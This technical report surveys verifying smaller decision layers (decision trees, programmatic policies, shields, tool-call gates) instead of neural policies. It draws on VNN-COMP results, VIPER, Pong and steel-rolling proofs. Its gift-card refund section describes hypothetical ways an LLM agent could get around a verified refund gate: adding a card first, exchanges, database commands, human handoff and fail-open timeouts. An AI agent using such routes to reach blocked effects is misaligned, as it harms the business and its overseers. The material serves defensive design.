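# Verifying abstract decision layers instead of neural policies

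## What is verified when the neural network is not

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, an agent's rule for choosing what to do next is called a policy. A policy maps states to actions. A thermostat's state is a temperature, and its policy fits on one line. For a warehouse robot, whose state includes whatever its cameras record, the policy may be a neural network with millions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Such a network is called a neural policy. A language model that can call software tools is also a neural policy. Its state is the conversation so far plus whatever the tools have returned, and its action is a reply or another tool call.

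Whoever is responsible for such an agent will usually want more than passed tests, since tests cover only the cases somebody thought to run. Formal verification aims for a proof. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) describes it as establishing that stated properties hold in every state and for every input that a formal model allows. The specification is the written statement of those properties. Such proofs are mostly infeasible for large neural networks, so much research instead verifies something smaller that sits between the network and the world. This report calls any such object an "abstract decision layer".

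Most of this verification relies on the same few tools. An SMT solver, such as Z3, decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all be true at once. An engineer gives it a description of the system and the negation of the desired property. Any solution it finds is a counterexample, and if it proves that no solution exists, the property is proved. A model checker explores every reachable state of a finite model and either confirms the property or returns a path to a violation. Temporal logic is a notation for properties that involve time, such as "no refund before the customer's identity is confirmed". A proof assistant, such as Lean or Isabelle, checks each step of a proof written by a person or a program. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) points out that language models are well suited to writing such proofs, because the checker rejects a bad proof whoever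 wrote it. It adds that no proof checker can catch a mistake in the specification.

### Why neural networks resist proof

*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) defines the verification problem precisely. It describes the environment by a function E, where E(s, a) is the state that follows when the agent takes action a in state s, and the policy by the probability of each action in each state. Given a set of failure states, a number of steps k and a threshold p, the verifier must show that, from every permitted starting state, the probability of reaching a failure state within k steps is at most p. The network, the number of steps and the set of failure states each make this difficult.

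Exact methods for the network mostly target rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which pass a positive number through unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. If every ReLU is fixed in one of these two modes, the network is a linear function and easy to check. But the modes depend on the input, so a naive solver has to consider up to 2^n combinations for n ReLUs. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, showed that verifying even simple properties is NP-complete, so every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. Their own solver does better in practice by delaying the split into cases. It allows temporary violations of the ReLU constraints, repairs them one by one, and splits into cases only where the repairs don't work. They tested it on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs, or about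 2 × 10^90 combinations, while earlier dedicated tools had handled only a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. The solver proved, for instance, that the advisory is always "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

Direct verification has improved a lot since then. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that the field's annual competition had eight teams and 25 benchmarks in 2025. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes the following round, in which thirteen tools took part. The table gives some results for the overall winner, α,β-CROWN.

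| Network | Property | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu controllers, 300 ReLUs each | Ten rules about turn advisories | 186 of 186 decided (139 proved, 47 refuted) |
| Safety certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables | Safe states lead only to safe states | 12 of 12 decided (6 proved, 6 refuted) |
| VGG-16 image classifier, 138 million parameters | Small pixel changes leave the label unchanged | 18 of 18 proved |
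| Vision transformers with two or three layers | Small pixel changes leave the label unchanged | 123 of 200 proved |
| Sentence classifier with one hidden layer of 128 units | Paraphrases keep the right label | 1,080 of 1,080 decided (418 proved, 662 refuted) |

Some of the ACAS Xu queries once took days, whereas the limit in 2026 was 116 seconds each. VGG-16, with 138 million parameters, is large by older standards, but its result consists of 18 statements, each about one image and one small range of pixel changes, and none of them shows that the original label was right. The vision transformers are very small and have about 60% accuracy. A lower-ranked tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 of their properties, but the benchmark leaves out almost every case with a known counterexample, so it is unlikely to reveal when a verifier wrongly reports success. Training a network to be easier to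 certify also lowers its accuracy. In one family of image classifiers that Ladner and colleagues list, accuracy falls from about 84% to 57% as the size of the tolerated pixel change rises from 2/255 to 8/255.

Time is another difficulty, because a controller acts repeatedly and each action changes what it observes next. *Closing the Loop* (2026), which presents a recent verifier for such feedback systems, defines safety over a fixed number of steps, as is typical. Such a verifier computes a set that contains every state the system could be in after one step, then uses that set to compute the next one. The set is always slightly too large. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study on drug dosing, explains that these errors compound from step to step, so the method can't provide guarantees over unlimited time. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) describes the same problem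 for a drone that could stay in the air for an arbitrary time. No available tool could handle the drone's dynamics over an unlimited period, so the paper uses two simpler tasks, one without the overall dynamics and the other without the unlimited horizon.

An inductive invariant is a set of states that contains the start and that no permitted step leaves. Once one is found, checking a single step is enough to guarantee that the system stays in the set forever. The safety certificates in the table use inductive invariants, though only for systems with at most six state variables. Finding an invariant is much easier when the component that chooses actions is small and has a readable structure.

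Verification is even harder for language models. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) works out that any sound method that treats the model as a black box must, in the worst case, query every possible text up to the chosen length. With a vocabulary of V tokens (words or pieces of words), the number of texts of up to n tokens grows as V^n. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 4 × 10^37 possible texts of eight tokens. Verification becomes feasible only where the inputs of interest have a compact symbolic description, such as a regular expression, and nobody has such a description for the messages a customer might send.

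Some researchers have tried to verify limited properties of the model itself. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether GPT-2's next token stays the same when the numbers that encode a short text change very slightly. At one perturbation size, it certified about 40% of 50 samples. With a smaller safety factor the rate was 54%, but some of those certificates were false. Doubling the computed error margin removed the false ones in the samples tried, but a margin tuned this way is an empirical safeguard, which is weaker than a proof. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) instead checks temporal-logic properties over several steps of text generation, within a bounded part of the process.

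Even a much faster verifier would need a specification to check the network against. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) says that if people could state in mathematics what it means for the network to be correct, "we probably would not need a neural network anymore". They can usually state only part of it, for example that small changes to an image should not change its label. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, says language models are hard to verify with classical formal methods because of their randomness and their use of natural language. Verifiers can handle much larger networks than they could nine years ago, at least for narrow properties, and that limit may well rise again, but faster hardware and better solvers do not supply the missing specification.

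### Four places to put the proof

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) argues that engineers should stop trying to make a large model the trusted core of a system, put explicit interfaces around it, and focus formal verification on parts whose correctness they can state. There are four main candidates for verification.

One option is to replace the network with a programmatic policy, which is a readable program or decision tree. Engineers can write it, learn it directly or extract it from a trained network. The program then chooses the agent's actions, so a proof about the program applies to the agent's decisions.

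A shield is a verified component that blocks or replaces the network's action when that action could lead to an unsafe state. The network still controls the system most of the time. The guarantee applies to the network and shield together, and it holds however bad the network is, though a bad network will make the shield intervene constantly.

If an agent writes out a plan before it acts, a plan validator can check the plan. The validator is a program that steps through the actions in a given model of the world, confirming that each can be executed at its point in the sequence and that the goal is satisfied after the last one. The check does not depend on how the network produced the plan.

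The remaining place for verification is the interface through which the agent acts. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) separate the model from its harness, the surrounding software that supplies it with context, holds its credentials and carries out its actions. They regard typed tool calls as the most legible action interface. A typed call names an operation and its arguments, so the receiving service can authenticate the caller and check the arguments before running the operation. These checks are much harder when the agent does the same job with mouse clicks on a screen. A tool-call gate is a deterministic check at this interface that admits or refuses each call.

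All four arrangements descend from an idea in computer security. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, described a reference monitor, a component that checks attempts by people or programs to reach a file, device or other resource. It has to intercept every attempt, resist tampering, and be small enough for people to analyse thoroughly. The programs it checks can be large, faulty or hostile. Three years later Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, included the same demands in a list of eight design principles. "Economy of mechanism" means keeping the design as small and simple as possible, "fail-safe defaults" means refusing access unless a rule permits it, and "complete mediation" means checking every access to every object. They also explained that security is hard to establish by testing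 because no number of successful runs can show that an unauthorised action will never happen.

A neural policy fits the role of the untrusted program well. But an operating system's monitor applies rules to files and processes, which the operating system itself creates and tracks. An AI agent's rules apply to things like pedestrians, patients and a customer's own gift card, which some other code has to identify.

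### When a proof carries over to the real system

Bacci and Parker state the formal condition that relates a small abstract model to the larger system it represents. An abstraction groups real states and has its own transition function F, which maps a group S and an action a to another group. The abstraction is sound if, for every group S, every real state s in S and every action a, the real successor E(s, a) lies in F(S, a).

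The rest of the proof is by induction. The real starting state is in the abstract starting group, and whenever the real state is in the current group, the condition guarantees that the next real state is in the next group. The abstract run therefore always contains the real one, so if no reachable group contains a failure state, the agent never reaches failure. Bacci and Parker prove the probabilistic version, in which the real chance of failure within k steps is at most the maximum chance in the abstraction.

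This argument depends on four conditions that the proof about the abstract layer does not establish. The specification must mark as failures the states people want to avoid. The observation mapping, the code that turns real states and effects into the facts and abstract actions the layer uses, must be faithful and place each real state in the correct group. Mediation must be complete, meaning every consequential action passes through the check, because the induction covers only the actions that F describes. Finally, the trusted computing base must work, meaning every component whose failure would void the guarantee, from the solver to the machine that runs the check.

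### A refund to the wrong gift card

An action can satisfy one condition and violate another, as a customer-service case shows. *τ-bench* (2024) is a benchmark in which a language-model agent serves simulated customers under a written policy. The retail agent must first identify the customer, by email or by name and zip code. Before making any consequential change, it must list the details and obtain an explicit "yes". Under the retail rules of its successor, τ²-bench, a refund must go to the order's original payment method or to a gift card already in the customer's profile. *LedgerAgent* (2026), which adds a gate to such an agent, traces one test case in which a customer had paid for a $989.70 tablet with a gift card and wanted the refund on a Mastercard. The agent offered to do this and the customer said yes, so the agent's refund call met the confirmation rule but broke the payment rule.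 The gate intercepted the call and returned the reason to the model.

Suppose now that a customer asks for the refund on gift card G, which is not on the account. An engineer writes the rule for a gate as follows:

*Admit refund(order, method) only if method is the order's original payment method, or method is a gift card in the profile of the customer who placed the order.*

To verify the gate, the engineer gives an SMT solver the gate's code and asks it to find an order, method and profile for which the gate admits a call that the rule forbids. The solver proves that no such combination exists. The proof covers every order and every card, and it holds however the customer words the request, because the conversation is not an input to the gate. The gate refuses card G because it is neither the original method nor in the profile. The money can still reach card G in several ways without contradicting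 the theorem.

The specification may be wrong. An engineer could leave out the requirement that the gift card already be in the profile, and the solver would then prove that the gate correctly enforces a rule allowing refunds to any gift card. A subtler error is possible if the agent can also add gift cards to a profile. It could add card G and then send the refund to it, and both calls would comply with the rule as written. "Already" in the store's policy presumably meant before the customer asked, so the specification needs a temporal property, such as that the card was in the profile when the conversation began. Such errors are common enough that researchers have measured how often they occur.

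Even if the rule is right, the observation mapping can be wrong. The gate needs a value for "the profile of the customer who placed the order", and some code has to fetch it. If that code takes the profile of whoever the agent identified, and two customers share a name and a zip code, the gate may check the wrong person's cards. If the harness fills in the profile from the agent's own notes on the conversation, the gate can treat a gift card as the customer's just because the customer wrote "my gift card G". The solver considered all possible profiles, but it could not confirm that the profile in memory matches the one in the store's database. The mapping from abstract actions to real ones can also fail. A payment service might respond to an unusable card number by issuing a new card to the email address in the request, and then the abstract action "refund to the original method" no longer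 describes what happens. Zheng and colleagues call the equivalent problem in robots and vehicles the symbolic–physical gap, with possible losses both when sensor data become symbols and when decisions become movements. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists correct and useful abstractions of the environment among the open problems for reinforcement learning.

Mediation fails when the agent can achieve the same effect without passing through the gate. Suppose the gate guards the returns tool, but an exchange for a cheaper item also pays the price difference to a card the agent names. The customer can then exchange the tablet for a cable and receive nearly the full price of the tablet on card G. An agent that can run database commands doesn't need a refund tool at all. Handing the case to a human colleague can have the same result if the colleague acts on the agent's summary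 without checking it. None of these actions violates the theorem, because it covers only calls to one tool.

*SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, describes the language model as an untrusted code generator whose output needs validation before anything executes it. Yet the survey includes the model's weights and system prompt in the trusted computing base, along with the software that runs the tools, the store of secrets and the index of internal documents. A verified gate removes the need to trust the weights for the one property it enforces, which is most of its appeal, but the other software must still be trusted. If the gate runs as a separate service and the harness treats a timeout as permission, an overloaded server is enough to let the refund through. Following Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults would prevent this.

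The verifier also has to be trusted. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues counted 94 results from NeuralSAT, the fourth-placed tool, that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and one from the winner. Many verification algorithms also reason about exact real numbers while the network runs on rounded ones, so their results can differ in a case close to the boundary. As a longer-term goal, Ladner and colleagues propose that solvers produce proofs for a separate program to check. Users would then need to trust a large solver less, but they would still have to trust the customer database and the payment service.

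## Proofs about programs that replace a neural policy

A programmatic policy replaces the neural network in the running system with a program, such as a decision tree or a short Python function. These programs consist of comparisons and arithmetic, so an engineer can give them to an SMT solver almost unchanged. The hard part is finding a program that performs well. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama used an existing method to train a decision tree directly on cart-pole, a standard exercise in which a controller pushes a cart to keep a pole upright. The tree scored about 104 out of 200 after 200,000 practice runs. A neural network reaches the full 200, so they trained a network first and then trained a tree to imitate it.

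### Copying a network into a decision tree

The simplest way to copy a network is to record the states it visits and the actions it chooses, then fit a tree to those examples. But the tree will make occasional mistakes, and a mistake can lead to a state the network never visited, where the tree has no examples to go on. An older imitation method, DAgger, deals with this by running the learner and recording what the network would have done in each state the learner reaches. VIPER, the method that Bastani and colleagues propose, adds a weighting of states. Each round has four steps:

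1. Run the current tree for a set number of episodes. (In the first round, run the network.)
2. Record the network's action in every state along the way, and add these examples to those from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a new training set from the pool, picking states in proportion to how much a wrong action could cost there.
4. Fit a new tree to that set with CART, a standard tree-learning algorithm.

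After the last round VIPER keeps the tree that scores best in validation.

The cost of a wrong action comes from the network's Q-function. Q*(s, a) is the total future reward from taking action a in state s and following the network's policy from then on. V*(s) is the same quantity when the first action is also the network's choice. For a tree π, the loss in state s is

ℓ(s, π) = V*(s) − Q*(s, π(s)),

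which is the reward lost by taking the tree's action once and then returning control to the network. If an episode has T steps, then T times the average loss over the states the tree visits is exactly the gap between the network's total reward and the tree's. CART has no way to minimise this loss directly, so VIPER samples each state with a probability proportional to

w(s) = V*(s) − minₐ Q*(s, a),

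the loss from the worst available action. In Pong, w(s) should be small while the ball is moving away from the paddle and large when it is about to go past.

A small example in the paper shows why agreement with the network is a poor measure of a copy's quality. An expert walks left along a corridor and then takes one step down to collect a reward of T. A policy that always goes left agrees with the expert almost everywhere, but it misses the final step and collects nothing. A policy that always goes right disagrees with the expert along the whole corridor, but it collects a reward at the opposite end that is less than one point below T.

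The weighting also gives a better performance bound. Let J be the negative of total reward, so that lower is better. With probability at least 1 − δ, one of the policies π̂ from N rounds satisfies

J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + Tε + Õ(1),

where π* is the network's policy, ε is the lowest average weighted training loss that any policy in the class achieves over those rounds, and Õ(1) is a term that does not grow with T apart from logarithmic factors. N has to be of the order of ℓmax² T² log(1/δ), where ℓmax is the largest possible weight. DAgger's bound has uTε in place of Tε, where u is the most that one wrong action can cost. If a single mistake ends the game, u can be as large as T, and the bound then grows with T². The new bound stays proportional to T provided the copy is accurate in the critical states.

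The bound holds only for an idealised version of the algorithm with a convex loss. Decision trees don't have a convex loss, so VIPER itself is a heuristic modelled on that version. The bound also concerns reward, and a policy with high average reward can still fail in a rare state. Neither limitation affects a later safety proof, because the proof is about the finished tree and doesn't depend on how the tree was produced.

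The weighting made the trees much smaller. To get a perfect score in the Atari game Pong, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes, while unweighted DAgger needed one with 7,967.

### A proof that a tree never loses at Pong

For a full proof of correctness, Bastani and colleagues built a simpler Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent. The ball bounces without friction off the top and sides of the screen, and the player slides a paddle along the bottom. The state consists of five real numbers (x, y, vx, vy, p), which give the ball's position, its velocity and the position of the paddle's centre. The screen is 30 units wide and 20 high, the ball's vertical speed is between 1 and 2 units per step, and the paddle reaches L = 4 units to either side of its centre. The player loses if the ball reaches y = 0 at a distance of L or more from p. A trained network lasted the maximum 250 steps in all 50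 test games. VIPER copied it into a decision tree of 31 nodes, which also played perfectly.

The proof has to cover games of any length, so it needs an inductive invariant. The paper proves that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen is back there within 40 steps, the time the slowest ball needs to fall the full height of the screen and climb back up. An ordinary invariant would require the ball to stay in the upper half, which it cannot do. A miss ends the game, so the paddle must have hit any ball that returns. Applying the 40-step result repeatedly covers a game of unlimited length.

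Checking those 40 steps is possible because both the game and the tree are piecewise linear. While the ball is in mid-air and the tree's comparisons all come out the same way, the next state is a fixed linear function of the current one. The rules of the game and the thresholds in the tree together divide the state space into finitely many regions S₁, …, Sₖ, each with its own linear map βᵢ. The SMT formula contains a copy of the state for each time step, from s₀ to s₄₀, and three groups of constraints:

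- For every t from 1 to 40, if sₜ₋₁ lies in Sᵢ, then sₜ = βᵢ(sₜ₋₁).
- The starting state s₀ has the ball in the upper half.
- None of the states s₁ to s₄₀ has the ball in the upper half.

If these have no common solution, the invariant holds for every real-valued starting position and speed. (The version the researchers ran is slightly simpler. It starts with a falling ball and only checks that the ball is moving upwards again in time.)

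Z3 found a counterexample. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle oscillated and could miss it, which had not happened in any of the 50 test games. The researchers could repair this either by adding a node at the top of the tree that chooses a safer action in the affected region, or by lengthening the paddle by one unit, to L = 4.5. With either repair, Z3 proved in just under five seconds that no counterexample remained. Lengthening the paddle leaves the controller as it was and changes the game so that the fault no longer matters. Some engineers can change the physical system in a similar way, for instance by fitting a stronger brake, but many will have to repair the controller.

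This proof needs the equations of the game. Bastani and colleagues did not have them for the Atari version, so they could not prove that their 769-node tree always wins, even though it had a perfect score. Instead, they proved a weaker result about how far the inputs can shift around a given state before the tree's action changes. This took under 2.9 seconds for each of five states. Reluplex, a network verifier from 2017, took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of them and timed out after an hour on the fifth. Reluplex was tested on a separate network trained on the same seven numbers as the tree, because the network that VIPER copied plays from raw images. The proof does not cover the observation mapping, which is the code that extracts positions and speeds from the images.

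Even known equations may be too complicated for the solver. Cart-pole has nonlinear dynamics, so the researchers replaced them with a linear approximation and proved that the pole stays up for the first ten steps. The tree had three nodes and the proof took 1.5 seconds, but it applies only to the approximation. They also tried to prove that a cart-pole controller is stable, meaning that the system settles towards its goal. Neither the tree nor the original network was stable, although both had perfect scores, because the score measured only whether the pole stayed up. They had to start again from a different teacher, a classical controller with a stability guarantee.

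### The network gets no guarantee

The fault that Z3 found in the toy Pong tree came from copying the original network, which did not have it. Bastani and colleagues add that they cannot know whether the network has other faults. A proof about the repaired tree does not settle that question, so an engineer who wants the guarantee has to run the tree instead of the network.

Some researchers test whether the properties they proved about the replacement program also hold for the original network. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, distilled the policies of several communicating agents into decision trees and verified the trees. They then ran the original networks in random simulations, where the verified properties held to within 0.6 percentage points. This is decent evidence that the trees resemble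 the networks, but anyone who deploys the networks because of these proofs is relying on the simulations.

The program usually performs somewhat worse than the network it replaces. On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, VIPER's decision tree needed 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network. If the loss is too large, an engineer can keep using the network and add a verified program as a fallback, which makes the program part of a shield.

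### Searching a language of controllers

A decision tree with a fixed action at each leaf suits a game with three moves, but a car needs continuous steering and acceleration. Engineers have long used PID controllers for such tasks. A PID controller compares a sensor reading with a target and computes its output from the present error, the accumulated past error and the rate at which the reading is changing. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) searched for policies in a small programming language. The user supplies a "sketch", a grammar of permitted programs. For the racing simulator TORCS, the sketch allows if-else branches that end in PID controllers, and the search has to find the branching conditions and all the numbers.

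Neurally Directed Program Search, as they call the procedure, also begins with a trained network. It then looks for a program e that is close to the network e_N, measuring the distance as

d(e_N, e) = Σ ‖e(h) − e_N(h)‖,

with the sum running over a set of recorded sensor histories h. In each round the search generates programs with a structure similar to the current one, tunes their numbers and keeps the closest. The new program then drives a lap, and the sensor histories from that lap join the set together with the network's actions for them. This is the same remedy as in DAgger, and it turned out to be essential. Without it, the search found no program within twelve hours that could complete a lap on either of two tracks. It also failed on both tracks without the sketch. Without the network to imitate, it found a slow program for the easier track and none for the harder one.

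The resulting acceleration program is three lines long and reads two of the car's 29 sensors. It sets a target engine speed of 0.44 on the simulator's scale if the car is within 0.001 of the centre line, and 0.40 otherwise. With a similar program for steering, the car completes the easier track in 61.56 seconds, compared with 54.27 seconds for the network. On the harder track, Aalborg, it takes 158.87 seconds, compared with 109.66 for the network.

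Verma and colleagues proved that if the last few engine-speed readings differ by less than 0.006 in total, the acceleration command changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. They also proved that the acceleration command lies between −54.53 and 53.03 for any sensor readings within their normal ranges. They concede that these bounds are of little use in TORCS, which clips commands to a fixed range anyway. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes stepwise guarantees from multi-step ones. The results for the racing programs are essentially stepwise, since they constrain individual commands, whereas the toy Pong theorem covers a whole game. Nobody proved that the car stays on the track, because that would need equations for the car and the road, which a readable program does not supply.

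### Which tasks have a short program

A verified program can replace a neural policy only if a small program that does the job exists, and there is little theory about when one does. *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Shabadi, Fijalkow and Matricon, 2024) gives some first answers for a simple family of navigation problems, in which a flat square is divided into polygonal regions and each region permits movement only in certain directions. It proves that an optimal program exists as a sequence of loops, in each of which the program moves toward a particular edge until it gets there, and it gives an upper bound on the program's length. One fixed direction per region is not always enough, because the shortest route may cross the same region twice in opposite directions. Earlier work had shown that in three dimensions no algorithm can always decide whether the target is reachable.

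The experimental evidence is broader. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) copied trained networks for 16 tasks into roughly 40,000 smaller policies, which were decision trees, linear formulas and very small networks. They rewrote some of these as plain Python, including the best of each type for each task, to compare how easy they are to read. The copies almost always matched the original on classic control tasks such as cart-pole, but fell short on average on simulated robots and Atari games. Some simple policies could play Pong, whose state has 20 variables in this version, but none reached the target score in Seaquest, whose state has 180. No type of policy gave the best balance of simplicity and score on every task. A tree did in Pong, and a small network did in a lunar landing task.

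The same study timed formal verification, but only for the small networks. For each environment, the researchers generated 500 random queries about whether any state in a given range leads to an action in a given range. The reported times, which cover queries where the answer was no, rose steeply with network size. The researchers left out trees because trees need a different solver, whose times would not be comparable. They make the same objection to the 2018 comparison between VIPER's trees and Reluplex. Smaller policies are therefore clearly quicker to verify, but there is less evidence that a tree is quicker to verify than a network that plays equally well. The gap has probably narrowed for small systems, since the best network verifiers now decide safety certificates for control tasks with up to six state variables, and toy Pong has five.

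Newer methods can work without a network to copy. In *Scheduling That Speaks*, Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026) searched directly for programs that schedule jobs on factory machines. A local search changes the structure of the program and a statistical optimiser tunes its numbers. One program computes a weighted sum of five quantities, such as the proportion of machines that are free, and uses the result to choose between established rules such as "shortest job first". A supervisor can read and edit the program, and no one has to check that it matches a network. But people chose the five quantities, and separate code computes them from the raw state of the factory, so a proof about the program would have to assume that the quantities are well chosen and the code is correct.

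### Do programs generalise better than networks?

Supporters of programmatic policies often also argue that these policies cope better with situations outside their training. In experiments by Verma and colleagues, programs completed laps on four unfamiliar tracks, while the networks crashed on all four. If this were a general advantage, it would partly make up for the lack of a proof about the car and the road.

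In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) suspected that the programs succeeded because they drove more slowly. They trained new networks with half the reward for speed along the track. The table combines their results with the original ones.

| Track | Program | Network, original reward | Network, cautious reward |
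|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| CG Track 2 | 1:40 | Crashed after 1,608 m | 1:48 (76% of networks finished) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | Crashed after 1,902 m | 1:54 (69% finished) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine 2 | 3:16 | Crashed after 1,688 m | 3:13 (all finished) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | Crashed after 3,232 m | 2:46 (all finished) |

The percentages leave out networks that never learned their training track. Only 13 of 30 learned CG-Speedway-1 and 4 of 15 learned Aalborg, so the cautious reward made training unreliable. But most of the networks that learned their track could also drive on other tracks, and they were faster than the program on the harder tracks.

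The researchers found something similar in Karel, a set of grid puzzles. Earlier networks had mostly failed when the grid grew to 100 by 100 cells. One kind received the whole grid as input, and another received only part of it but had a built-in memory, which makes a network harder to train. A simple network that received only the neighbouring cells and its own last action, similar to what the programs received, got a perfect score on four of five large puzzles. Neither approach did well on a parking task. Two of 30 programs solved all 100 test cases and no network did, but the average success rate was 16% for programs and 18% for networks.

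Rajabpour and colleagues do think that programs have an advantage when a task needs a data structure that networks struggle to learn. In an open maze with few walls, a search driven by a language model produced breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm that works on mazes of any size, while a network with memory mostly failed even on small mazes. This result comes from a single run, and breadth-first search assumes that the agent can jump between distant cells. Overall, their results weaken the case for using programs to guard against unfamiliar conditions but do not affect the case for verification.

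### Controllers written by a language model

Language models have made programs much easier to produce. In *Code to Control* (2026), for example, a language model reads records of past episodes and writes a Python controller to maximise expected reward. (Language models also write robot plans as code, but each plan serves one task, whereas a controller must choose an action in every state it meets.) High reward does not imply safety, so someone must still state and check the safety requirements.

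Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026), in *From Language Models to Control Policies*, did this for hot steel rolling, which squeezes a heated slab thinner over a series of passes. Before each pass the controller chooses how much thickness to remove, how long to wait and how fast to roll. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote controllers in Python and revised them using detailed feedback from a physics simulator. The best one scored 55.5 on the scenarios used in the search, against 41.0 for a simple controller written by hand. The researchers then audited 174 of the programs by translating their code into constraints for Z3. Three of the specifications concern safety:

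- The reduction never takes the slab below its target thickness.
- The reduction never exceeds the mill's limit for a single pass.
- The reduction is never negative.

Z3 proved all three rules for all 174 programs, and the whole audit took a median of 0.05 seconds per program. This result depends heavily on the software around the programs, which gives each one an "action mask", a list of the reductions currently allowed. The largest allowed reduction is the smallest of the mill's limit, 70% of the slab's thickness and the distance left to the target. The proofs show that any reduction within the mask satisfies the three rules, and the simulator enforces the mask before every step in any case. In a real mill, a wrong thickness measurement would give a wrong mask, and the proofs would not protect against that error.

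The best single program still failed to finish 5 of 42 jobs outside the conditions of the search. One of these jobs was to roll a 100 mm slab down to 2 mm. The program reached 5.400015 mm, which left 3.400015 mm to remove, but the mask allowed a reduction of at most 3.4 mm. The program has a finishing rule that removes everything that remains if the mask permits it, and the extra 0.000015 mm kept that rule from applying. Another rule then chose a reduction of 0.5 mm. The simulator ignores reductions below 1 mm, so the slab did not change, and the program repeated the same choice until the episode ended.

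All three safety properties still held, because a controller that never rolls the slab cannot make it too thin. The specification lacked a progress property. Siboni and colleagues suggest requiring the program to remove at least 1 mm whenever at least 1 mm remains and the mask allows a 1 mm pass. The 2 mm target was also outside the 5 to 15 mm range that the proofs assume, but the same fault occurs within that range. With a target of 5 mm, the program removes 2.0 mm from a 7.00 mm slab but only 0.7 mm from a 7.05 mm slab. Trying to prove progress should therefore have exposed the problem before any slab got stuck.

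The safety rules also don't cover force. On 81 standard test jobs, the best program exceeded the mill's force or torque limits 13 times, compared with 4 for the handwritten controller. Z3 analyzed only the program's code, but force depends on the behavior of hot steel under a roller. To rule out excessive force, the researchers would have had to give the solver a model of the steel as well.

Their verifier also had errors. One specification requires that a thicker slab get at least as large a reduction as a thinner one. The translator could not handle some of the array operations in the programs, and where it failed it kept an old value of the variable. For the best program, this meant the verifier checked a constant reduction of zero, which trivially satisfies the rule. It "proved" the property this way for 63 programs, including the best one, which violates it. Another check compared a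 formula with itself and passed all 174 programs. After the repair it passed 98, and the rest went to randomised testing. The researchers found these errors only when they ran the audit on the whole collection. An engineer checking a single controller might well have missed them after seeing a reassuring result.

In practice, they dealt with the stall by running more simulations. Simulating a job takes well under a second, so an operator can try several programs on each new job and use the best result. Four programs chosen this way from the larger of two pools completed all 42 unfamiliar jobs.

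### Checking a small network directly

If the environment is small enough, the network can be verified directly, without a program. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, had language models write the numerical weights of small neural networks and then checked the networks themselves. The checking software starts from the initial state, runs the network to get its action, adds every possible next state, and repeats this until it has covered all reachable states. The model checker Storm then computes the probability that the network meets a temporal-logic requirement. This approach doesn't analyse the inside of the network, so the number of states matters far more than the structure of the policy. The largest model had 16,496 states, and the largest networks had two hidden layers of 32 units. Toy Pong has infinitely many states, so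 this procedure would never finish, and the solver has to exploit the structure of the tree.

One task requires a taxi to complete two jobs without ever carrying a passenger on less than four units of fuel. In one run, the language model's first network met this requirement with probability 1, although it chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of states. The language model then edited the weights to match a list of optimal actions more closely, which raised agreement to 98.4% but lowered the probability of meeting the requirement to 0. One round of feedback from the model checker restored the probability to 1. A proof about a tree may therefore not carry over to the network the tree imitates, because two policies can agree in nearly every state and still differ in one that affects safety.

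Like the Pong proof, these results depend on a complete description of the environment, and they cover only the property that was checked. Gross took six networks written for two taxi jobs and checked them on three. All six completed the first two jobs with probability 1, and four also completed the third with probability 1. The other two completed the third with probability 0 because they failed in states that arise only after the second job, which the original property did not cover.

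## Proofs about safety filters that run beside a neural policy

Replacing a neural policy with a program usually reduces performance somewhat. A safety filter, or shield, avoids much of this loss because the network still chooses most of the actions.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with the task of sorting a list. Suppose engineers have verified bubble sort, which is simple and slow, but cannot verify a much faster program. They can still use the fast program if they run it in its own virtual machine, allow it only to rearrange the items and not to add, delete or change any, and check afterwards that the list is in order. If the check fails or the time runs out, bubble sort sorts the list instead, so the output is correct even when the fast program is faulty.

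### A network with a verified backup

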